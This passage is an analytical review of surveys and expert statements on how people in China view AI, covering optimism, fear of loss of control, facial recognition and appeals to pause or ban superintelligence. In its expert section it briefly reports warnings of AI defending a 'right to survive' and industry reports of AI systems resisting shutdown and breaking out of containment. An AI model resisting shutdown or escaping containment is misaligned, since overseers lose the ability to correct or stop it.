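Jeffrey Ding argued in a 2021 issue of his newsletter that the evidence for a gap in enthusiasm for AI was much weaker than Americans assumed. He was responding to Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who had described Chinese citizens as optimistic about AI but admitted that he had never been to China and was relying on what visitors told him.

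The best evidence for Work's claim was the 2019 World Risk Poll, which covered 142 countries. Pollsters asked whether machines or robots that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next twenty years. Only 9% of Chinese respondents expected mostly harm. The pollsters interviewed more than 3,700 people in China face to face, so they could reach people who would never join an online panel.

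Ding pointed out that the pollsters had left out Xinjiang and Tibet, which ChinAI puts at about 5% of the population, though China's 2020 census suggests a figure nearer 2%. More importantly, Ding noted that 20% of Chinese respondents answered "don't know", while very few Americans did. People in some countries are more willing than others to admit that they have no opinion, so comparing the remaining answers is risky.

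The missing regions are too small to matter much. The "don't know" answers could matter more, but even if everyone who gave one expected harm, the Chinese total would have been only 29%. These answers do make it unclear how many people were enthusiastic. Since 9% expected harm and 20% were unsure, at most 71% could have expected AI mostly to help.

Ding also cited polls that pointed the other way. In a survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 77% of Americans expected AI to have a mostly or very positive effect on how people work and live over the next ten years. He concluded that he did not know whether the Chinese public was more optimistic than the American one.

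That was a reasonable conclusion in mid-2021, but later data make it hard to maintain. Ipsos, Edelman, and the University of Melbourne and KPMG have all found China far ahead, using different questions. Hidden "don't knows" can't account for this. Even if a fifth of Ipsos's Chinese respondents in 2026 had no real opinion and agreed only because the question pushed them to, 65% of the sample would still have seen more benefits than drawbacks, 27 points above the unadjusted American figure.

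These polls can't show whether respondents in China felt free to answer honestly, or why they are so hopeful. One common explanation for their hope is trust in government. The polls also rely heavily on people who answer surveys online, so the 2019 face-to-face interviews remain useful despite their age.

Another of Ding's examples, a four-country survey by Genia Kostka and colleagues, has held up better. In it, only 17% of Chinese respondents supported private companies' use of facial recognition, compared with 30% of Americans. The later polls don't contradict this, because none of their headline questions concerns a particular use of AI. People can be excited about AI products in general and still object to a shopping centre scanning their faces.

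## Surveys on particular dangers and on loss of control

People in China can be optimistic about AI overall and still see dangers in it. In one poll, 63% agreed that AI might get out of control. City residents worried more about AI's harms in 2023 than in 2019, and in another survey few people wanted private companies to scan their faces. The surveys vary greatly in quality, and none gives a reliable estimate of how many Chinese adults expect AI to escape human control.

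### The Paper's poll on loss of control

*The Paper*, a state-backed outlet, ran a poll in early March 2024. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. The outlet did not ask them to weigh AI's benefits against its dangers.

Many of the 63% may well have had a favourable view of AI, since agreeing that something "might" happen only means thinking it possible. In the survey that Xinhua apparently drew on, most Chinese respondents were concerned about AI's negative outcomes, but most also thought its benefits outweighed its risks.

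Respondents may have understood the undefined phrase "loss of control" in different ways, since 失控 is an everyday word that people use of cars with failed brakes, angry crowds and runaway prices. Some may have thought of fake videos that spread faster than the police can remove them, and others of companies that ignore the rules. Others may have thought of a machine that nobody can switch off, which is what AI safety researchers usually mean by the phrase.

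Over two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, an age group that makes up roughly three in ten Chinese adults. This skew probably has only a modest effect on the result. If 67% of the younger respondents and 55% of the older ones agreed, which would produce the poll's 63%, weighting each group by its share of the adult population would lower the result to about 59%. If the older respondents were instead more worried by the same 12 points, weighting would raise it to about 67%. Only a very large difference between the age groups could turn the majority into a minority.

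A bigger unknown is how the respondents came to take part. If they were readers who chose to answer a poll about AI, they may also have differed from other people their age.

### Growing worry among city residents

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, has surveyed a much broader group. Its public opinion laboratory questioned 4,000 people in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. Yang and Zhang (2024) compared the results in *Cognition and Empowerment*.

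The laboratory sorted China's 287 larger cities by population, selected 20 of them, and set quotas so that the respondents in each city matched its population. It targeted adult internet users in cities that together have 560 million people. The survey left out villagers and people who are not online, and its quota sample was not random. But the method doesn't depend on contacts in the AI field, whereas CLAI partly relied on them in 2021.

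The two surveys' respondents differed in their experience of AI. In July 2023, only 12.5% of the city residents surveyed had come across "robot writing", although ChatGPT had been out for eight months. Three months earlier, 85% of the people who answered CLAI's poll on the open letter had used products based on large AI models. The two questions aren't identical, but the gap is large. Most city residents had encountered facial recognition (over 80%) and smart home devices (65%).

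Agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points between the two surveys, while agreement with "I am optimistic about AI" fell. Both changes appeared among younger and older people, and among people with and without a degree. Interest in AI as a topic also fell, from 67.5 points to 59.8.

These points are average scores on a scale that goes up to 100, not shares of people who were worried. The average for the statement "I worry AI may replace my job" was about 45 in 2023, which is compatible with very different shares of city residents fearing for their jobs. If the laboratory scored the five possible answers as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, an average of 45 could mean that 60% of respondents mildly agreed and everyone else strongly disagreed, or that nobody agreed and most people chose the middle answer.

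The rise in worry is too large to be due to chance. With random samples of 4,000 and 5,000 people, the margin of error on the change would be at most about 2 points. The true margin is larger because respondents came from only 20 cities, but it would have to be almost five times the random-sample margin to cover the whole increase.

"Harms" could mean many things, so it is less clear what people were worried about. Yang and Zhang point to media coverage of fraud, invasions of privacy, unemployment and ethics. When the laboratory asked in 2023 which recent AI stories people had followed, the most common choice, at 49.4%, was criminals using AI for telephone and online fraud. Two months before the survey, police had publicised a case in which fraudsters took 4.3 million yuan in ten minutes from the legal representative of a technology company in Fuzhou. Yang and Zhang do not report a question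 about extinction or about AI escaping human control.

Younger people were more afraid that AI would take their jobs, while people over 35 were more anxious about failing to keep up with technology. People without a degree were more worried about both. More than 60% of respondents said that they were actively learning about AI.

Yang and Zhang describe the public as having become calmer and more rational, and call the earlier mood "blind optimism". The scores don't justify these labels, since people can lose interest in AI, or start to worry about it, for good or bad reasons. Some of their explanations are also doubtful. Respondents in 2023 were less likely to place China in the top tier of AI, which Yang and Zhang attribute partly to the American systems ChatGPT and Sora. But OpenAI announced Sora only in February 2024, seven months after the second survey.

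The decline in optimism and the rise that Ipsos found between late 2021 and 2026 could both be accurate. The two series overlap by less than two years, so optimism could have fallen before 2021 or recovered after 2023. People may also have come to value AI products more while worrying more about what criminals do with them.

### Rogue AI and existential threats

The World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023) describes one Ipsos survey of 34 countries in which 27% of respondents thought that a rogue AI program could cause problems around the world that year. Concern was significantly higher in China, India and Indonesia.

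This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people in China like AI because they can't imagine it going wrong. One possible explanation is that people who expect AI to become powerful soon expect both more good and more harm from it. India, where excitement and nervousness are both high, fits this pattern. The question was much broader than extinction, though, since a trading program that caused a stock market crash would also count as a rogue AI causing problems around the world.

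A later Ipsos survey did ask about humanity's survival. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) commissioned it for *Beyond Killer Robots*, a study of opinion on military AI in nine countries, including China. Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each country between late January and early March 2026. It set quotas for age, gender and region, and removed people who rushed through the questionnaire or failed attention checks. In China it relaxed the quotas slightly to finish on time.

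Respondents rated four statements about AI's dangers on a scale from 1 to 7:

- AI is likely to cause widespread job losses.
- People risk losing control over their lives as AI makes more decisions.
- AI will help political parties manipulate voters.
- Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity.

The sample is much better than those of the earlier Chinese surveys on existential risk, but the wording has problems. "Unchecked" makes the last statement easier to accept, because a respondent can agree with it while trusting the government to keep AI in check. The second statement is about losing control over one's own life, so someone who is tired of letting an app choose their route to work could agree with it without having thought about a machine that resists being switched off.

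The wording also varied between languages. The original German statement was that uncontrolled AI development *will* pose an existential threat, while the French and English versions had "could". The average rating was 5.03 in Germany and 5.65 in France, and the weaker claim may be one reason the French agreed more. The Chinese version was translated from the English, so it probably had "could" too. Comparing China with Germany on this question would therefore be risky.

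Jungherr and colleagues list each country's averages in a supplement, but an average rating can't be converted into the share of people who fear an existential threat. Their results therefore can't be compared with the 68% in CLAI's 2021 survey or *The Paper*'s 63%.

Their main analysis combines the four statements into one measure of perceived risk. Across the nine countries, people who saw greater dangers in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may see military AI as a strategic necessity.

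Surveys made in China since 2024 that ask about loss of control (失控) or extinction are hard to find. The 2026 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, published on 14 July, is a natural place to look for them. Any new survey would reach people who have heard more about the subject. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss-of-control risks. Someone who agrees with a statement about loss of control today may be repeating an official warning, which was less likely when *The Paper* ran its poll.

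### Germany and China compared

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, asked a very small sample about a far wider range of dangers. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from creating jobs to destroying humanity. Each participant rated 15 of them, chosen at random, on how likely each one was, how risky and how useful it would be if it came true, and how good or bad it was overall.

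The researchers recruited participants through their own social networks and asked people to pass the survey link on. A Chinese graduate student sent it to friends, colleagues and family. The sample included 60 participants from China and 52 from Germany. Among the Chinese participants, nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and there were 41 women and 16 men.

If 60 people each rate 15 of 71 statements, the average number of ratings per statement is

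60 × 15 / 71 ≈ 12.7

The real number was probably lower because participants skipped some ratings. Brauner and colleagues report over 1,200 ratings on each scale from the two countries together, or about 17 per statement. If participants in both countries skipped ratings equally often, about nine of those 17 came from China.

The table shows the average ratings for four of the dangers, on a scale from −100% (lowest) to +100% (highest).

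| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood, China | Risk, China | Likelihood, Germany | Risk, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 55.6% | 100.0% | 46.7% | 40.0% |
| destroys many jobs | 52.8% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 44.4% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −37.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 70.4% |
| destroys humanity | −19.0% | 14.3% | −54.2% | −20.8% |

The 100% for criminal misuse means that every Chinese participant who rated the statement gave it the highest possible mark for risk, not that everyone in China fears it.

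**Such agreement is a sign of a tiny group.** If 80% of a population would choose the highest mark, nine people picked at random would all choose it about once in every seven or eight attempts, but a hundred people would do so only about once in five billion. Unanimity among hundreds of raters is therefore almost impossible unless the whole population agrees. The study produced 568 averages (71 statements on four scales in two countries), so a few unanimous results aren't surprising. For example, the Germans who rated the statement that AI "knows my secrets" all gave it the lowest possible overall mark.

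Some of the other averages make little sense. German participants rated the risk of AI destroying humanity below the midpoint, but put the risk of AI increasing social justice at 83.3%. Perhaps some participants confused how bad an outcome would be with how likely it was, or a few odd answers skewed the average. Either way, the table can't establish that people in China are unworried about losing control of AI.

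Averages across all 71 statements are more reliable because they draw on hundreds of ratings. The Chinese participants saw less risk than the Germans (3.5% compared with 18.4%) and more benefit (21.5% compared with 7.1%). This fits the larger polls, though the participants were mostly young, educated people reached through the researchers' acquaintances.

The Chinese participants seem to have been optimistic even though they took risk into account. Brauner and colleagues calculated how strongly a statement's perceived risk and benefit predicted its overall rating. Risk and benefit counted about equally among the Chinese (coefficients of −0.46 for risk and 0.48 for benefit), while benefit counted about twice as much as risk among the Germans (−0.34 for risk and 0.72 for benefit). Each statement had so few raters that random noise could have distorted these coefficients, so the difference needs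 to be confirmed in a larger sample.

Brauner and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues, which measured acceptance and fear of AI separately in China and Germany. The Chinese sample was more accepting of AI than the German one, but the researchers did not find a corresponding difference in fear.

### Facial recognition by private companies

People in China are more favourable than Americans to AI in general, but not to every use of it. In polls on general attitudes, China leads by between 34 and 55 points. *Between Security and Convenience* (2021), a study of facial recognition by Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel that ChinAI cited, found that acceptance of the technology's use by private companies was 13 points lower in China than in the United States (17% compared with 30%). The study is a good test of whether Chinese enthusiasm extends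 to particular uses, because many people in China already knew the technology.

Brauner and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that acceptance of facial recognition is higher in China than in Germany, so the result doesn't show that people in China reject the technology altogether. Both findings can be true, because a person may be happy for the police to use face scanners at a railway station but not want a supermarket to record when she shops.

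Other surveys contain hints of the same distinction. The students in Beijing ranked surveillance and loss of privacy first among AI's dangers. In Brauner and colleagues' study, the Chinese participants saw some benefit in AI supervising people's behaviour in public (41.0%) but not their private lives (−37.0%). Each figure comes from about a dozen people at most, but the gap is in the expected direction.

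Kostka and colleagues' results are several years old and concern a single use of AI. They show that enthusiasm is not uniform, but they provide little evidence of how people feel about more capable systems.

### Surveys by Chinese state media

The largest recent survey comes from China Media Group, the state broadcaster, which presented a report on AI and daily life at a media forum in Chongqing on 10 June 2026. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the report is based on 100,000 questionnaires from more than 150 cities and 300 counties, and covers how people see AI, how they use it and what they expect from it. The group's research institute and its finance channel produced the report, according to CRI's *CMG, '2026 중국 AI 민생 데이터 보고서' 발표* (2026), a notice from the broadcaster's Korean service.

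Neither announcement mentions any question or result about danger, so the report can't yet count as evidence of whether people in China are worried. According to 24 Chasa, the data cover 2006 to 2026. Few people would have had much of an opinion on AI in 2006, so the report may draw on a long-running survey of living conditions to which the broadcaster later added questions about AI.

The survey could still be valuable if the broadcaster publishes its questions and methods. Its coverage of 300 counties is more interesting than its 100,000 questionnaires, because it suggests that the survey reached small towns and perhaps villages, which most of the other surveys miss. If the survey asked about job losses or loss of control, it could show whether people there share city residents' worries.

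CGTN, the same group's international channel, also publishes polls about AI. In a July poll reported in CGTN (2026), 85.4% of respondents said that AI's rapid development was creating new challenges for global security and governance, and 92.6% were concerned that deepfakes and false information could erode trust in society.

These figures are no evidence about opinion in China, because CGTN polled internet users around the world. Its report doesn't give the number of respondents or how many of them were Chinese. If 5% of the respondents lived in China, the total could have been 92.6% even if none of them were concerned about deepfakes, provided nearly everyone else was.

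The poll is weak evidence about world opinion too. CGTN published the results just after China put forward proposals on AI governance at a conference in Shanghai, and several questions closely matched Chinese policy. For example, 82.6% of respondents agreed that more developing countries should help write the rules for AI. People who follow a Chinese state channel and choose to answer its polls are probably more sympathetic to that policy than most people.

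## What Chinese experts have said and signed

Several of China's most prominent AI scientists have publicly warned that AI could escape human control or wipe out humanity, and a few have signed a call to ban superintelligence. Others doubt that today's methods will ever produce a machine that capable, or think more immediate dangers deserve attention first.

A public statement shows that a particular person was willing to put their name to a view but, unlike a survey, it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree. If 20 of a country's 1,000 AI professors sign a warning, the other 980 may disagree with it or may never have heard of it.

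### Warnings of extinction and loss of control

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said that people had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech, in which Yao blamed either the nature of computers or malicious people for the danger.

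Zeng, who ran the 2021 and 2023 surveys, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI risked "causing the extinction of humankind" in both the short and the long term. He added that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people and that finding one might take decades. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was still no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe.

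Both of Zeng's statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The memo is useful for finding quotations and their dates, but MIRI compiled it to show that China is willing to cooperate on AI, so it is a poor guide to the balance of opinion.

Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, compared AI with nuclear technology in 2023. He said that if humankind had a choice, it might be best not to discover dangerous materials such as uranium. In 2020, Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity expert at Guangzhou University, warned of disaster if AI systems came to defend a "right to survive" and harmed people to protect themselves. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes both men.

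In a 2022 speech, Zhang Bo said that people had already lost control of AI while its intelligence was still rudimentary. He was talking about how hard it is to control the behaviour of neural networks, not about machines resisting their makers, and his examples of present dangers included biased algorithms and faked videos. But he has also said that if machines become more intelligent than people, people will lose control of them.

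Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, and Huang Tiejun co-wrote the 2021 paper on defences against dangerous general AI. Wasil and Durgin quote Peking University computer scientists, probably from the same paper, as saying that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems keep improving themselves.

The 2021 paper shows that senior scientists took the danger seriously, but its solutions are less impressive. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, the paper proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, then says in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult. It also presents "consciousness" both as something to develop and as a source of danger.

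### What each appeal asks for

Chinese experts have signed several international appeals, which make very different demands.

| Appeal | What it asks for | Signatories in China include |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun, Zhang Yizhe |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction a global priority, with no specific measure | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhan Xianyuan |
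| International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023–2026 | Safety research, testing, limits on dangerous systems and international cooperation | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | An enforceable international agreement on limits for AI by the end of 2026 | Tang Jie, Brian Tse |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Peng |

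Only the open letter called for the six-month pause covered in the Chinese surveys, and some people who signed it said little about extinction. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quotes Alfonso Ngan, an engineer at the University of Hong Kong, who talked about giving teachers time to adapt their homework and assessments. Zhang Yizhe of Nanjing University of Science and Technology (his full name and post appear in a repost by Communications Today) hoped for better coordination between the big companies, but said he didn't agree with everything in the letter.

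Anyone could add a name to the letter online, and the Future of Life Institute still invites people to report signatures added in error. Signatories who discussed their decision with a reporter are therefore more reliable examples than names that appear only on the list.

The Statement on AI Risk, released on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Signing it does not commit a scientist to supporting a pause in AI development.

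TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported that three of the more than 370 signatories were Chinese experts when the statement was released. That is less than 1% of the signatories, but it doesn't measure how many Chinese experts agreed with the statement. The number probably depends more on whom the organisers, a non-profit in San Francisco, could reach than on what people in China thought.

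The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists write joint statements. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell near Oxford in October 2023, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The participants asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to define red lines and to shut down every copy of any system that crossed one.

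A 2024 statement from the dialogues warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, put more immediate dangers first. Its statement predicts that people with very few resources will be able to launch some state-level cyberattacks within a year. It then discusses biological weapons, and mentions loss of control only as a further danger that the world should prepare for. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in Chinese and English.

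Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed the London statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The meeting was about attacks that use AI, so the change of emphasis doesn't mean that they had stopped worrying about extinction. The signatories called for a legal agreement under which dangerous cyber abilities would trigger testing and a delayed release. That would slow the spread of a finished model but not the training of the next one, so it differs from the open letter's proposal.

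The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. This could take much longer than the six months the open letter called for. But the ban would cover less, because a company could obey it and still train a model well beyond GPT-4, provided that the model fell short of superintelligence.

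Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also signed this statement, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large language models, signed it as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compares eight AI companies and lists no other company leader who signed. It lists no signatories from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and a few staff members each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

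Zhang Peng signed even though the ban could one day apply to his company. It would also apply to larger American rivals, so signing was not necessarily against the company's interests. Tang Jie, who founded Z.ai, was among the first to sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to its *Individual Signatories* list.

### How signatories differ from other researchers

The same few people appear repeatedly in these lists. Singer and colleagues trace China's discussion of catastrophic risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Many of the experts who later pushed for a Chinese AI safety institute had strong ties to the government and to foreign researchers, and Tsinghua was their main base. Yao, Zeng and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan help lead the resulting association, whose main role is to represent China in international discussions.

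Yao has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. An engineer at an ordinary company is less likely to be invited to Oxford or Venice, and her employer may not want her to criticise its products. Some engineers like her may share Yao's fears without ever signing anything, so the lists of signatories could understate concern as well as exaggerate it.

Signatories may also want to be seen as far-sighted. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers this plausible, especially for people who took up the subject recently and have said little of substance. Commercial interests could matter too, since Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems. But the essay makes a good case against dismissing Chinese warnings as a show for foreigners. Most of the statements it cites are in Chinese, and many come from speeches to audiences in China.

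### Doubts about language models

Other leading scientists have argued that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will not lead to general AI. The most forceful is Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He has compared the achievements of China's models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports his view that making existing models larger cannot produce general AI, partly because they lack causal and mathematical reasoning.

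The complaint about mathematics is out of date, as newer models have become very good at it. The broader argument is still current in China. Caixin's May 2026 commentary *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* says that the strategy of building ever-larger models is "hitting a wall".

Many experts who doubt language models also worry about extinction. They may expect general AI to come from a different kind of machine and fear it just as much. Among the critics of language models whom Hannas and colleagues discuss, Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin, Huang and Tang each signed at least one of the appeals in the table. Zeng thinks that beneficial AI must imitate the structure of the human brain, and he is trying to build such a system.

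Doubts about large language models affect the case for a pause, because if the models are a dead end, stopping work on them for six months would do little to prevent a dangerous superintelligence. Someone else might be developing one with another method. Zhu wants China to pursue general AI along several paths, using less data and giving machines values of their own.

Researchers outside China share these doubts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general AI. Hannas and colleagues set out to collect criticisms of language models, so their list, like a list of people who signed warnings, does not show how common these doubts are within China.

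### Objections to a pause

Leading Chinese technology companies rejected a pause almost immediately. They said on 30 March 2023 that they didn't want to stop or slow work on GPT-4 technology and would try harder to develop AI responsibly, according to *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), an opinion column in the state-run China Daily. The column's own headline supported a pause. In CLAI's poll a few days later, a little under half of the practitioners who worked on large models opposed the pause.

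Huang's position is harder to classify. He signed the open letter, and in mid-2025 he credited it with delaying GPT-5, although OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. In the same interview, he said that people should respond to danger by building stronger shields rather than blunting the spear. Perhaps he thought a short pause would give defenses time to catch up, but he doubted that people would ever invest as much in managing risks as in development.

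In March 2023, a pause on systems above the level of GPT-4 would have constrained OpenAI more than its Chinese rivals, which had yet to match GPT-4 and could have used the time to do so. Some people object that a pause would be unfair to countries that are behind. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries should share in AI's benefits and that "no country should be left behind". Someone who agrees might resent a freeze that left the best systems with the few companies that already had them.

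Zhu makes a related complaint about American influence. In an interview for *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), he objected to a "U.S.-dominated narrative" in which other countries can't overcome their lack of data, chips and computing power. He wants China to stop rushing to respond to foreign ideas. He was talking about how to build general AI, but a scientist with these views has reason to be wary of an American proposal to stop building it.

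Some Chinese experts have proposed a power to halt AI in an emergency. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in late 2025 that the State Council, China's cabinet, should have legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He also acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars disagreed about whether China needed a comprehensive AI law, according to *AI Safety in China*.

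A report that Zeng co-led for the World Internet Conference in November 2025 proposed a similar power at the international level. Countries would agree in advance on how to suspend risky experiments and stop using dangerous models. Under either plan, development would continue until somebody identified a grave danger, whereas the open letter called on laboratories to stop first and work out the safety rules during the pause.

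### CAICT's ranking of the dangers

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, acknowledged loss of control in a 58-page report on 24 November 2025 but did not treat it as urgent. It ranked dangers by how severe they would be, how likely they were and how mature the technology was. *AI Safety in China* summarises the result:

| Danger | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Priority |
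|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harms already present in current systems | High | High | – | High |
| Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in general AI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |

CAICT ranked loss of control low among its priorities for governance, but still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

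The method itself ranks future dangers lower. General AI scores low on maturity because nobody has built it yet, and that is also a large part of why a near-term loss of control seems unlikely, so the same fact lowers its ranking twice.

A different method could reverse the order. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a leak exposes the records of 10 million people next year, and a 0.01% chance that an AI system kills all 1.4 billion people in China. Multiplying each chance by the number of people affected gives 9 million expected exposed records and 140,000 expected deaths. Most people would consider the deaths much worse, even though the AI catastrophe is 9,000 times less likely than the leak.

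The ranking carries some weight because its four authors came from the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, CAICT and an industry alliance, according to ChinAI. But it comes from a single report, not a vote among Chinese experts.

Official language has since become more urgent. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference that countries must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". In September, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, described AI as increasingly able to improve itself and said people should watch whether its development might exceed human control. According to MIRI, the committee also covered industry reports of AI systems resisting shutdown and breaking out of containment. Such reports make it harder to treat loss of control as a distant problem, though CAICT may not have changed its ranking.

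### A comparison of Chinese and American leaders

Wasil and Durgin made the most direct attempt to compare what leaders in the two countries say. They concluded that experts in both were concerned about general AI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control.

For China, they first searched for 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for general AI, and used the results to find further keywords, such as those for existential risk and alignment. They gave priority to government officials and to academics at institutions that advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. For the United States, they focused on policymakers and testimony to government bodies.

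The study looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, so it can show that such statements exist in both countries, but not that experts in the two countries are equally worried. Such a search would produce much the same list of quotations whether 20 or 500 of a country's 1,000 leading experts were afraid.

Wasil and Durgin call their method subjective, say that they did not try to describe the debate about how likely the risks are, and note that they had no access to private discussions. They attribute the fear of extinction in China to an "influential minority" of scholars, but this is an impression rather than a count, and they give no closer estimate of how common the fear is.

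They also found that the two countries define dangerous output differently. Chinese standards treat political content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, as a security risk. The committee that wrote those standards also told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves.

### International surveys of AI researchers

A large survey could show how common these fears are among researchers who don't sign statements. In March 2026, O'Donovan and colleagues published what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses.

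Of the 3,765 respondents who named the country where they worked, 8% said China, or about 300 people. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report Chinese answers separately. A random sample of 300 would give a rough national result, with a margin of error of at most 5.7 percentage points, but these respondents were not a random sample. The questionnaire was only in English, and fewer than one in twelve of the people invited took part.

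Across all countries, 3.4% of those who answered an open question about their biggest worry named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The researchers present this as a corrective to the attention that extreme dangers receive. Their point is fair as a matter of priorities, but the question could not detect whether someone who most feared fraud also thought extinction possible.

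Even separate figures for China on this question would be of limited use. If researchers in China answered like the other respondents, only about ten of the 300 named existential risk. With a random sample of that size, the true share could be from about 1% to 5%.

Across the whole sample, researchers who considered general AI inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Zeng and Sun found a similar combination of fear and enthusiasm in China in 2021.

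Grace and colleagues' results for researchers educated in China or elsewhere in Asia are older and concern the timing of advanced AI. The main source for the percentage of Chinese AI experts who see an existential risk is still the small group of honoured scientists in the 2021 survey.

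## Whether the answers can be believed, and what explains the optimism

Many people in China overstate their support for the government when pollsters ask about it directly. AI is a safer subject to discuss, so concealment probably explains only a small part of Chinese optimism about it. Even a large correction for concealment would leave Chinese respondents more optimistic than Americans in most polls. The results on pausing AI development are less reliable, because a little concealment could reverse the balance of opinion.

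It is harder to say why people are so hopeful. Polls give some support to two common explanations, that people find AI useful in everyday life and that they trust institutions. The others rest mainly on essays, history and indirect evidence.

### How a list experiment works

Preference falsification means misstating one's opinion for fear of punishment or disapproval. Researchers often look for it with a list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones.

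Suppose a pollster wants to know how many people think China should slow down AI development. She randomly splits 1,000 respondents into two halves. The first half sees three harmless statements: "I prefer tea to coffee", "I find long train journeys relaxing" and "I like getting up early". On average, this half agrees with 1.40 statements. The second half sees the same three statements plus "China should slow down AI development". On average, it agrees with 1.75.

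Because each person got a list at random, both halves should like tea, trains and early mornings about equally. The extra 0.35 must come from the fourth statement, so about 35% of people agree with it. If only 20% say so when she asks them directly, about 15% are hiding their opinion.

Answering "two" does not reveal a respondent's view of AI. Because answering "four" would reveal it, researchers choose harmless statements so that few people would agree with all of them.

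The method is much less precise than a direct question. If the standard deviation of the answers (a measure of how widely they vary) is 0.9 in both halves, then

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.9²/500 + 0.9²/500) ≈ 0.11

The true share is therefore probably between 24% and 46%. Asking the same 1,000 people directly would reduce the margin of error to 2.5 points, but it would measure what they are willing to say, which may differ from what they believe.

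### How much people overstate support for the government

Researchers have mostly used list experiments in China to study political support. Their results vary a great deal:

| Survey | Question | Asked directly | List estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face, 2012–13 | Trust in the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| Face to face, 2014 (direct) and 2015 (list) | Trust in county or district officials | 37.8% | 23.4% | 14 points |
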